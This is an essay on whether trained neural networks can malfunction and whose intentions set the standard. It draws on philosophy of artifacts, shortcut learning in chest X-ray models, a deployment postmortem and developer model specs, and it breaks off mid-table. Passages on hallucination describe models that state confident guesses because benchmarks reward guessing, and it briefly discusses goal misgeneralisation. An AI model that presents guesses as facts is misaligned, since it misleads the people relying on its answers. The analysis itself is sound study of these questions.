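# Whether a Trained Neural Network Can Malfunction, and Whose Intentions Set the Standard

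## Function, malfunction and trained networks

A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. People apply the word to organs, tools, machines and computer programs, including artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fixed by a training process rather than a programmer. For most things, the source of the standard is fairly clear. A screwdriver is supposed to turn screws because its designer meant it to, and kidneys are supposed to filter blood because natural selection kept them for doing so. The source is less clear for a trained network, because its developers wanted something from it, its training process kept some behaviours and removed others, and its users have expectations of their own. These standards usually agree, so nobody needs to ask which one counts. When they disagree, a network can be defective by one standard and work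 correctly by another.

The question comes up in policy as well as in philosophy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category includes both everyday unreliability and scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user". The "or" matters because developer and user may intend different things. The definition does not mention the training process.

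### What a thing is for and what it merely does

"Malfunction" is a normative word, meaning that it measures a thing against a standard instead of only describing it. The fact that a pump moves two litres an hour doesn't show that anything is wrong with it unless it is supposed to move more. This standard involves no praise or blame, but it does require a distinction between having a function and performing it. If a thing's function were whatever it did, nothing could malfunction, not even a stopped heart. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) notes that philosophers have sometimes used this distinction to test theories of function, requiring an acceptable theory to let a thing keep a function that it fails to perform.

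The stock example of a function is that of the heart, which is chiefly to pump blood through the arteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) includes this among its examples of claims about purpose. Hearts also make a thumping noise, which is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but nobody thinks that hearts are for making noise. *Function and Teleology* explains the difference by history. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so the pumping helps to explain why there are hearts today, and the noise does not. The same reasoning applies to windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they remove water. Neander (2022) defends the biological half of this idea in *Functions as Selected Effects*, arguing that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A rival view ignores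 history and bases the heart's function on what its beating contributes to the larger system around it. This view also counts the noise as a mere effect.

A thing's function cannot be defined as whatever things of its kind usually do. Hearts make noise as regularly as they pump blood, but making noise is not their function. The definition also fails to account for faults that most items of a kind share. Tooth decay is common enough to be statistically normal, but a decayed tooth is still defective.

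### Failures that are not malfunctions

A thing can perform badly without malfunctioning. Floridi and his co-authors point out that a well-functioning anti-aircraft missile can miss through bad luck. It malfunctions only if it could not have hit a target of the kind its designers built it to hit. A missile built for slow-moving aircraft that cannot catch a modern jet is the wrong tool for the job, but there may be nothing wrong with it. Misuse is not malfunction either. If someone props a door open with a telephone and the door swings shut, the telephone has not malfunctioned, because its designer never meant it to hold doors and people do not commonly use telephones that way.

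All of this applies to a network that reads chest X-rays. One wrong answer on an unusually murky scan may be bad luck. A network built for adults may be the wrong tool in a children's ward, and a clinic that runs it on knees is misusing it. Stray inputs also turn up. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found an X-ray of a skull, labelled with lung diseases, in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Whatever a chest network outputs for that skull is poor evidence that the network is faulty.

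### Types and tokens

Judging whether an item malfunctions also requires something to compare it with. Philosophers call a kind of thing a type and a single instance of it a token, so a model of dart gun is a type and each gun in the shop is a token. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a cheap dart gun that often misses. It is working properly if it hits about as often as other guns of its type, because nobody can reasonably expect it to match an expensive professional gun. Those other guns must be in working order, since a broken gun is still broken even if the others are too. Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. A token dysfunctions when it falls short of what one can justifiably expect of its type, and it misfunctions when it produces an unwanted, avoidable side effect.

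Sometimes a whole type of object has a design fault. If a type of ballpoint pen writes badly on most paper because of how its makers designed it, every pen of that type shares the fault, even though each works as well as the design allows.

For networks, the type is a model with a given set of trained numbers, and the token is one running copy. A company may run thousands of copies at once, and a flaw in the numbers appears in every copy, unlike a worn part in one car. But each copy also belongs to wider types, such as "chest X-ray reader", and it can be typical of its model while being a bad chest X-ray reader.

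### How people make a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The network receives an image as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, combines the results, and passes a new number to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, for example a probability that the patient has pneumonia. Changing the weights can change the output for the same image.

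People choose the network's architecture (the number of units and how they connect), its training data (often examples with the right answer attached), and its training objective (the quantity that training is to raise or lower, such as a reward or prediction error). An algorithm then runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the weights by hand or chooses the intermediate patterns. Bengio and colleagues describe image networks in which optimisation produces early layers that pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers that combine these into faces or objects.

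In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays. They picked an existing architecture, started with weights from earlier training on ordinary photographs, shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, chose the error measure, and set training to stop after three passes through the data without improvement. These decisions were few compared with the network's 6,963,081 parameters. The researchers also say that the available methods for finding out which features of an image drove a prediction are inexact.

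Developers first train a large language model on billions or trillions of examples, then train it further, in part by rewarding outputs that people prefer. They alternate this further training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. The developers' wishes therefore affect the weights only through the architecture, the data, the objectives and the choice of which trained model to keep.

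### What "misaligned" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as misaligned if it has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions of" developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The term therefore needs a reference point, since a system might be misaligned with its users but well aligned with its developer. The report uses the developer's intentions when it explains how misalignment arises, and that is the sensible default. Unless someone names another party, a misaligned network is one whose goals or behavioural tendencies conflict with what its developer intended. It can acquire them from an objective that poorly represents what the developer wanted (goal misspecification) or by learning the wrong lesson from the training data (goal misgeneralisation).

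A misaligned network conflicts with somebody's intentions. This conflict is a malfunction only if those intentions determine what the network is supposed to do, and whether they do is disputed.

### A network that reads the hospital's mark

A hypothetical case illustrates the dispute. A developer trains a network to detect a lung disease, using 1,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Hospital A sees far more of the disease. Each hospital's scans carry its own mark in one corner, such as a metal letter that technicians place beside the patient. Later, a third hospital starts using the network. All of its scans happen to carry A's mark, and half of its patients have the disease.

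| Scans | Ill | Healthy | Output of a network that follows the mark | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 500 in training | 450 | 50 | "ill" every time | 450 |
| Hospital B, 500 in training | 50 | 450 | "healthy" every time | 450 |
| New hospital, per 500 | 250 | 250 | "ill" every time | 250 |

There is also a real sign of the disease, a shadow on the lung, which matches the label in 80% of the training scans. The mark matches it in 90%. If the shadow is wrong equally often at both hospitals and among both ill and healthy patients, a network can do no better by using both than by using the mark alone. The shadow and the mark then disagree in 260 of the 1,000 scans, and the mark is right in 180 of those and the shadow in 80. The network therefore does best by following the mark whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring the shadow.

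The trained network relies on the mark. It is right on 90% of the training scans and on half the scans at the new hospital, where it flags every healthy patient as ill. If it had relied on the shadow, it would have been right about 80% of the time at the new hospital, assuming the shadow is as reliable a sign as before.

Something close to this has happened. Zech and colleagues trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient's scan gets a higher score than a healthy patient's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two sites, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the scans from the two training sites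 by hospital alone gave 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of those scans, partly from metal tokens in the corner of the image.

Their most telling experiment varied only how common pneumonia was at each training site. When 5% of patients from both sites had it, the AUC was 0.739 at those sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other site, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia. These networks also kept some ability to detect disease, whereas the invented one has none. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

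Newer systems may still have this problem. Pedersen and colleagues studied whether MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, relies on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, since a drain in a scan reveals the diagnosis. Classifiers attached to MedCLIP's image network did only slightly better on scans with drains (0.840) than on scans without them (0.812), but their confidence rose in the later layers in a way consistent with relying on drains. The evidence is suggestive at best, because three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye contained a drain that the labels had missed.

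At the hypothetical hospital, the network does no better than chance, and the doctors want to know whether it is malfunctioning. The first standard is the developer's intention. The developer intended the network to detect disease, and it has never done so, even at hospitals A and B, where the mark happened to give the right answer nine times in ten. By this standard the network malfunctions, although someone might prefer to call it badly made because every copy has the same flaw.

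The standard set by selection in training suggests the opposite, that the network has not malfunctioned. Training kept the network's tendency to follow the mark because it reduced errors, and the network follows the mark just as strictly at the new hospital. Its results are poor because the conditions there differ from those in training.

If users' expectations set the standard, whether the network malfunctions depends on where it is used. Doctors at A and B expected about nine right answers in ten and got them. Doctors at the new hospital read the same figure before they bought the network, but they get five in ten. By their standard it malfunctions, even though it worked well enough at A and B and its weights have not changed since.

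## Whether software can malfunction

A trained network is software, and some philosophers hold that software cannot malfunction. If they are right, the doctors at the new hospital should stop asking whether their X-ray reader is malfunctioning and ask who designed it badly. Floridi and colleagues argue for this view in detail, starting with ordinary machines. Their conclusion about software depends heavily on how they define faults in cameras and ovens.

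### Dysfunction and misfunction in ordinary machines

A token dysfunctions when it falls short of what one can justifiably expect of its type, either because it is unreliable or because it is ineffective. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable. It usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the part it is supposed to turn. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it moves every time but leaves streaks. Both dysfunction, since sound motors and wipers do better.

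A misfunctioning machine can do its job but also does something harmful. Floridi and colleagues cite a recall notice for some Olympus film cameras whose defective flash circuits made them overheat. The cameras took good pictures but could burn the photographer.

Floridi and his co-authors prefer to treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how a camera performs its function of taking pictures. Someone might object that this condition is part of the function itself, so an overheating camera is failing at its function and there is no need for a second kind of malfunction. Floridi and his co-authors reply that such a description of the function could never be complete, because it would also have to exclude smoke, foul smells, distracting noises, interference with other appliances, and so on.

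A misfunction is often caused by a dysfunctional part. A water heater that gives off carbon monoxide probably has a failed seal. But Floridi and colleagues also describe a gas oven that scorched the floor because the manufacturer had not fitted an adequate heat shield. No part of the oven had failed, and every oven of that model had the same problem. The type misfunctions because it is poorly designed, so the remedy is to recall the model instead of repairing one oven.

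Cars have the harmful side effect of polluting, but people do not usually say that a car is malfunctioning because it has an exhaust. The philosopher Maarten Franssen proposed that a malfunctioning thing has features that give a person a reason not to use it. Floridi and colleagues find this too broad, because pollution is some reason not to drive. Requiring a decisive reason would be too narrow, because a car with a horrible squeal is malfunctioning even though it may still be well worth driving.

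They conclude that the difference is whether the harm is avoidable. Cars can run without squealing and ovens can cook without scorching the floor, but an engine that burns petrol has to produce exhaust. Harm is avoidable, in their sense, if an alternative of comparable usefulness is available without extraordinary effort. They expect that people may start to count pollution as a misfunction as clean vehicles become available at similar cost.

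Two further definitions follow from this. A token misfunctions if and only if using it produces a side effect that is a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the same type do not produce. A type misfunctions if and only if its tokens typically produce a side effect that is a reason not to use them, and there are "in principle" comparable types with the same function that do not produce it.

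### The argument that no copy of a program can malfunction

A programmer writes source code in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run. Floridi and colleagues use "software token" for one copy of the resulting file, such as the copy of Skype on a particular laptop, and "software type" for the compiled program that all the copies share.

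Suppose that a programmer wants a program that multiplies two whole numbers, x\*y, but types x+y by mistake. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Most people would say that it malfunctions. Floridi and his co-authors disagree, and their reasoning comes to this:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of its type.
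2. Once the programmer has written the code, the code fixes the function of the software type. The function of this program is therefore to compute x+y, even though the programmer wanted x\*y.
3. Every copy has the same instructions, so on sound hardware every copy computes x+y equally well.
4. If one copy does worse than the others, the cause lies outside it, in the hardware or in some other software.
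5. Therefore no copy of a program can dysfunction.

The fourth premise covers some awkward cases. If a cooling fan stops and the processor melts, the hardware has failed. If a compiler bug turns correct source code into wrong instructions, the fault belongs to the compiler. The compiler is itself a program whose copies all share the bug, so the same argument applies to it. But Floridi and colleagues call it debatable whether physical damage to a stored program, such as a scratch on a disc that corrupts one instruction, counts as a software malfunction.

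Floridi and colleagues accept that computers go wrong. *Miscomputation* (2013), an earlier paper by two of them, Fresco and Primiero, classifies the ways this happens. Malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts use the word, is only one type of miscomputation in that classification. Floridi and colleagues hold the programmer responsible for the design error in the x+y program.

The second premise is the weakest because it makes the program's function whatever the program does, which leaves no room for malfunction. Floridi and colleagues can answer that they still allow for failure, since the code can fail to match the specification, the statement of what the program was for. That is a sensible way to trace a fault to its source, but it comes from a decision to judge each copy by its code. Someone who bought the program to multiply numbers justifiably expects 12 and has no reason to accept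 that decision.

A token misfunctions only if it has a side effect that normal tokens of its type lack. All copies of a program share one design, so a side effect that comes from the design will appear in every copy, and there will be no normal copies to compare them with. Floridi and colleagues illustrate this with a 2008 update to the game EVE Online. The update used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. They trace the harm to the update's design, which every copy shared.

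### When a whole type of software misfunctions

Floridi and colleagues allow that software types can misfunction in a limited sense. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. Every copy does this, so no copy is worse than the others. But OpenOffice Writer, a rival word processor, can perform the same steps without restarting. Both programs belong to a broader type, which the paper calls a supertype, defined by the functions the two share. This version of Word misfunctions compared with other programs of that supertype.

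One of the paper's referees asked what would happen if Word were the only word processor in the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that Word would still misfunction if a program could meet the same general requirements without restarting, even if no such program exists. A simpler reply would be that Word falls short of a corrected version of itself. They reject this as empty, but a corrected Word seems little different from a merely possible rival that does everything Word does. They also say it is unclear whether even these cases are genuine misfunctions, because the cause is always an error in the design or specification.

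If comparison with a broader type is allowed for side effects, it should also be allowed for failures. Floridi and colleagues accept this for cameras, saying that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the x+y program is dysfunctional compared with programs for multiplying numbers. Their argument may show that no copy of a program is worse than the other copies, but it does not show that a whole software type cannot dysfunction.

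### The reply of de Haas and Houkes

According to *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025), the case against malfunctioning software depends on two presuppositions. The first, "complete control", is that a software engineer fully determines a machine's behaviour by writing its software. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a self-contained unit through which the engineer exerts this control. If both were true, anything that went wrong on sound hardware would be the engineer's error. De Haas and Houkes find both ideas throughout the literature on software engineering but argue that current practice fits neither.

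Engineers lack complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. A program that makes 50 independent yes-or-no choices has 2^50 possible routes, more than a quadrillion. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. *Software intensive science* (Symons, 2014) similarly concludes that the number of routes limits what standard methods of error correction can do in research that relies on programs with many such choices.

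This is a good objection to blaming engineers for every failure, but a weaker one to calling the failures design errors, because an error nobody could have found may still be in the design. If the x+y slip were hidden in a program of ten million lines, it would be harder to blame the programmer for missing it, but the slip would still be there.

The objection to self-containedness weakens the argument more. De Haas and Houkes point out that creating and running software now involves many people and many intermediate steps. They argue that its performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without any hardware failure or design error. This contradicts the third and fourth premises above, which together imply that a copy can do worse than other copies only when something else is broken.

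The EVE Online update partly supports them. The update did its damage because the operating system relied on a file of the same name. An identical copy could have been harmless on a machine whose operating system had no such file, so what a copy does depends on its surroundings as well as its instructions, even when the hardware is sound. It is still reasonable to call the update badly designed, since its programmers could have checked the name. Classifying a failure is much harder when two programs each meet their own specification and fail only in combination. In a summary of the paper, de Haas (2025) says there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

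Floridi and colleagues could still insist that something must be at fault in each such case, such as the update, the operating system or the decision to run them together. But then "design" would mean the arrangement of everything on the machine rather than the design of the program, and perhaps nobody designed that arrangement.

### What counts as the design of a network

The argument about copies seems to suit networks well, since all copies of a model have the same weights. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently without either being faulty. Both copies still have the same probability of giving each answer. If one copy answers wrongly and another correctly, we have to compare many more of their answers to learn anything about either copy.

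Given the same scans, the new hospital's copy of the X-ray reader would give the same outputs as the copies at hospitals A and B. It is therefore no worse than they are, and on the 2015 argument it does not dysfunction. Whether the model has a design fault depends on what counts as its design. In the x+y program, the design is the code that the programmer wrote to meet the specification, but a network has no single equivalent.

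One candidate for the design is the set of weights. Like the compiled program, the weights determine the output for each input, and every copy shares them. If they are the design, the X-ray reader works perfectly, because its weights make it follow the hospital's mark. This has the same flaw as the claim that the x+y program is for adding. Calling the weights a design is also odd, because nobody drew them up. The programmer could repair x+y by changing one character, but the X-ray reader has no mistyped character to correct. To make it look at the lung, its developer would have to change the data or some other part of the training, and then train it again.

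The training code is closer to what people wrote. Suppose the design is the whole recipe, meaning the architecture, the data, the objective and the program that adjusts the weights. Each run of the recipe then produces a token. The tokens can differ, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so dysfunction becomes possible again. If nine runs out of ten produce networks that are right on 90% of the training scans and the tenth produces one that is right on 60%, the tenth network is worse than the other nine.

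But this comparison can favour the wrong network. If the tenth network happens to use the shadow on the lung instead of the mark, it will get fewer of the training scans right, and anyone who compares the networks by their training results will judge it defective and probably discard it. Yet it is the only one of the ten that detects the disease at all, and it would do far better than the other nine at the new hospital. So a recipe sets a standard only when combined with some view of what the recipe is for.

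The remaining candidate is the behaviour the developer intends, whether published or only in mind, which corresponds to the specification in ordinary software. By this standard, the X-ray reader fails, and Floridi and colleagues would say that the model has a design fault but its copies do not dysfunction. Someone who compares it with chest X-ray readers in general could say that the model dysfunctions, just as their imaginary camera does. Under both descriptions, the failure comes from something every copy shares, so the choice between them matters less than it seems.

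The X-ray reader does not misfunction. A misfunctioning thing can still perform its function, as the overheating camera can, but this network cannot detect the disease. The networks of Zech and colleagues are a more natural case of misfunction, because they could still detect some pneumonia. One could call their reliance on the hospital a misfunction, provided that a comparable network could avoid it. Results from the networks trained on equal rates of pneumonia at both sites suggest that one could, at least in part.

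### A copy that does worse than its siblings

A copy of a model sometimes performs worse than other copies with the same weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same kind of server, so some people got repeated bad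 answers while others noticed nothing.

The other two bugs affected how Claude's words were chosen. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it picks one of the most likely. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. At about the same time, a change to the code for picking tokens exposed a bug in a compiler. The compiled code was supposed to find the most likely tokens quickly, but under some conditions it returned the wrong ones.

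These are clear cases of dysfunction if the token is a running copy, meaning the weights together with the machine and software that run them. An affected copy was less reliable than a normal copy of the same model, and retraining would have been the wrong remedy. Anthropic instead corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty configuration and changed the method of picking output tokens. The weights determine what a properly running copy should compute, so an engineer can use them as a standard for checking a suspect copy, though not for judging whether the model is a good one.

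Floridi and colleagues can answer that the compiler bug was a fault in the compiler, not in Claude, and they could say something similar about the faulty configuration. The routing error is harder to fit into their scheme. The servers were built for a different kind of request, the model was unchanged, and the mistake was in how Anthropic connected the two. This supports de Haas and Houkes on self-containedness, because the quality of the answers depended on much more than the model. It gives less support to their stronger claim that performance can degrade without any design error, since people had made a mistake in each of the three cases, though not in the model.

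The incident also shows that such a dysfunction can be hard to notice, since recognising that one copy is worse than the others requires knowing how well the other copies perform. Anthropic reported that its routine tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs affected different servers at different rates, so users' reports were inconsistent.

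### Confident false answers and the test of avoidability

Language models also state falsehoods even when every copy is running properly. Researchers call plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations. Nearly all language models produce them to some extent, and they are a good reason not to rely on a model. Hallucinations therefore easily meet two of the three conditions for type misfunction. The third is that a comparable type could avoid the side effect.

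If a model's function is to answer factual questions correctly, a false answer is a failure to perform that function and may not be a side effect. But a model that invents a stranger's date of birth both lacks the information, which is an incapacity, and presents a guess as a fact, which it could avoid. The invented date can therefore count as a side effect even if the missing knowledge does not.

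*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial proof that such errors are unavoidable. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been turned into assistants. The proof connects producing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. In a test where half the items are valid statements and half are randomly chosen errors, any language model can be used to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely produced errors would therefore also be good at recognising them. So where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model must produce errors.

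In its simplest form the result is:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The result of the division is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, for example, one day of the year is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated, roughly, when its probabilities match how often things are true. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small for base models, because the usual training objective penalises poor calibration. If both corrections are negligible and the model gets 10% of the test wrong, at least 20% of its output will be false.

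Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an old statistical idea, that the number of things seen once helps estimate how many remain unseen.

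By the test of avoidability, a base model that makes such errors resembles the car with its exhaust, because the errors result from imitating the whole range of its training text with realistic probabilities. But the proof does not cover every possible model. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This system would be far less useful than a language model, so it is not a comparable alternative in the sense that Floridi and colleagues require. It does show that a system can answer some questions without making these errors.

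Developers can also train a model further to admit when it does not know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to do so because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

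"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. This is above zero only when p is above 0.75, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above that threshold. The paper argues that the main existing tests should adopt this kind of scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would do little good while all the others went on rewarding guesses.

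Alongside the paper, OpenAI, where several of the authors worked, published an example comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. On a test that counts only right answers, o4-mini would still score slightly higher. The models probably differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading. But it is good evidence that o4-mini could have avoided most of its false answers while losing few right ones, which makes it a misfunctioning type by the definition of type misfunction. The newer model's 26% error rate is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on whether a model of similar usefulness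 could have avoided those errors too.

This depends in turn on how strictly one reads the definition. The definition requires only that a comparable type be possible "in principle", and since someone can nearly always imagine a model with fewer errors, almost every language model would misfunction. Floridi and colleagues' explanation of "avoidable" is more demanding, because it requires an alternative that is available without extraordinary effort. On that reading, a model whose weights have not changed can begin to misfunction because a developer has released a better one. They accept much the same result for cars, whose exhaust may become a fault once clean vehicles are cheap and common.

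## The developer's intentions as the standard

Comparing a model with its copies or rivals shows how well it does, but not what it is supposed to do. To find that out, one can ask what its makers intended. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known reason for looking to the maker when he argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a machine's physical make-up does not settle which of its outputs are errors.

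Kripke, writing about meaning, asked what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition and not a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If the person has never added larger numbers, all of their past answers fit both rules. Kripke argued that we can't settle the matter by building a machine that embodies the person's rule and counting whatever it outputs as right, because a real machine is finite, so it can't handle every pair of numbers, and because it can break down. Its wires may melt or its gears may slip, and nobody wants to count the resulting answers as right. But to call them errors, we have to know which program the designer intended the machine to follow. If another designer had wanted the wires to melt at exactly that point, the same machine would be working as intended.

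Anyone who accepts that people have intentions can use Kripke's point to say what a malfunction is. This does not solve his puzzle, since one can still ask what makes it true that the designer had addition in mind.

The developer's intentions set the standard for weights as well as wires. Suppose a second developer wants to sort an archive of scans by hospital and ends up with exactly the same weights as the X-ray reader that was meant to detect disease but follows the hospital's mark. The two networks differ only in what people call their outputs ("ill" and "healthy" for one, "A" and "B" for the other). The second network does its job perfectly on scans from hospitals A and B. Nobody could tell from the weights alone that one network is a failed detector of disease and the other a successful detector of hospitals.

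### The account stated exactly

On the intention-based account, an artifact malfunctions in given conditions if and only if:

1. its designer intended it to do something, F, in conditions of that kind; and
2. in those conditions, it either cannot do F as reliably and as well as the designer intended, or does F with a harmful side effect that was avoidable.

The first condition rules out misuse, such as running a network designed for chest images on images of knees. The second concerns what the artifact can do, so a sound missile that misses through bad luck does not malfunction. On this account, an artifact can malfunction even if no copy of it works better. If a programmer wants to multiply but types x+y, every copy of the program malfunctions, because the programmer's purpose, not the code, sets the standard. Similarly, a diagnostic system built exactly to a bad design malfunctions if that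 design stops it from doing what its designer intended.

The verdict on the X-ray reader depends on what exactly its developer intended:

| What the developer intended | Hospitals A and B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the disease from signs in the lungs, at any hospital | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Give about nine right answers in ten, by any means, at any hospital | Works | Malfunctions |
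| Give about nine right answers in ten, by any means, at A and B only | Works | Wrong tool for the job |

The first row is the most natural description of what people want from a medical test. A developer who learned that the network was using the corner of the image would probably be dismayed, even if no hospital had yet complained. But someone who builds a quick prototype for two hospitals might have intended only what the third row describes.

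It would help if developers wrote down their intentions beforehand. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, propose eight questions for them to answer in writing, starting with what the model is meant to achieve. Ideally the answer covers the model's task, the reason for it, the kinds of data the model will work with and the setting where people will use it. A developer who had answered this question properly would have told the new hospital which row of the table applied.

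### Where developers publish their intentions

Two developers of large language models have published long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI published the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. The newest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

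OpenAI uses the Spec much as the intention-based account would suggest. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it explains that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It also admits that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, and gives four reasons:

- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, which OpenAI treats as "a serious bug".
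- Training cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

The last of these describes the X-ray reader. The account would also count the middle two as malfunctions, provided that OpenAI intended the model in question to behave properly in those situations. The first is different because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and about three months ahead, so parts of it are plans for later models. A model does not malfunction by failing to do what its developer hopes its successor will do. The Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but it doesn't always show which model the intention applies to.

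Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character and conduct may not fit the description. It wants to know where this happens, but adds that a failure to fit need not mean that Claude is thoroughly misaligned. It also wants Claude to support human oversight, partly because training may have produced bad values without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to correct them.

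This difference in style affects how easily anyone can identify a malfunction. A single answer can break a rule, but an observer may need to see many answers before concluding that a model lacks the character its developer intended.

The constitution also shows why the account has to distinguish a developer's standing intentions from its wishes on a particular day. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical. Such a refusal would go against the request but would carry out what the company intended when it wrote the document.

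OpenAI also tests its models against its Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 specific points. A language model scores each answer from 1 to 7, and a median score of 6 or 7 over five gradings counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have raised its own result.

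The scores are more useful for comparing models with one another than for estimating how often a model malfunctions. They do not show, for example, that GPT-5.4 Thinking malfunctions 13% of the time. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones, with none of the tricks that some users try.

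### Gaps in what developers intended

A developer cannot think of every situation, so an account that relies on intentions may not cover the unexpected ones. Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties probably did not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

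Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that training objectives have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. The X-ray reader's developer could have run into any of these:

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a training objective has gaps | What might happen with the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything | The designers cannot think of everything | Nobody thinks about the mark in the corner |
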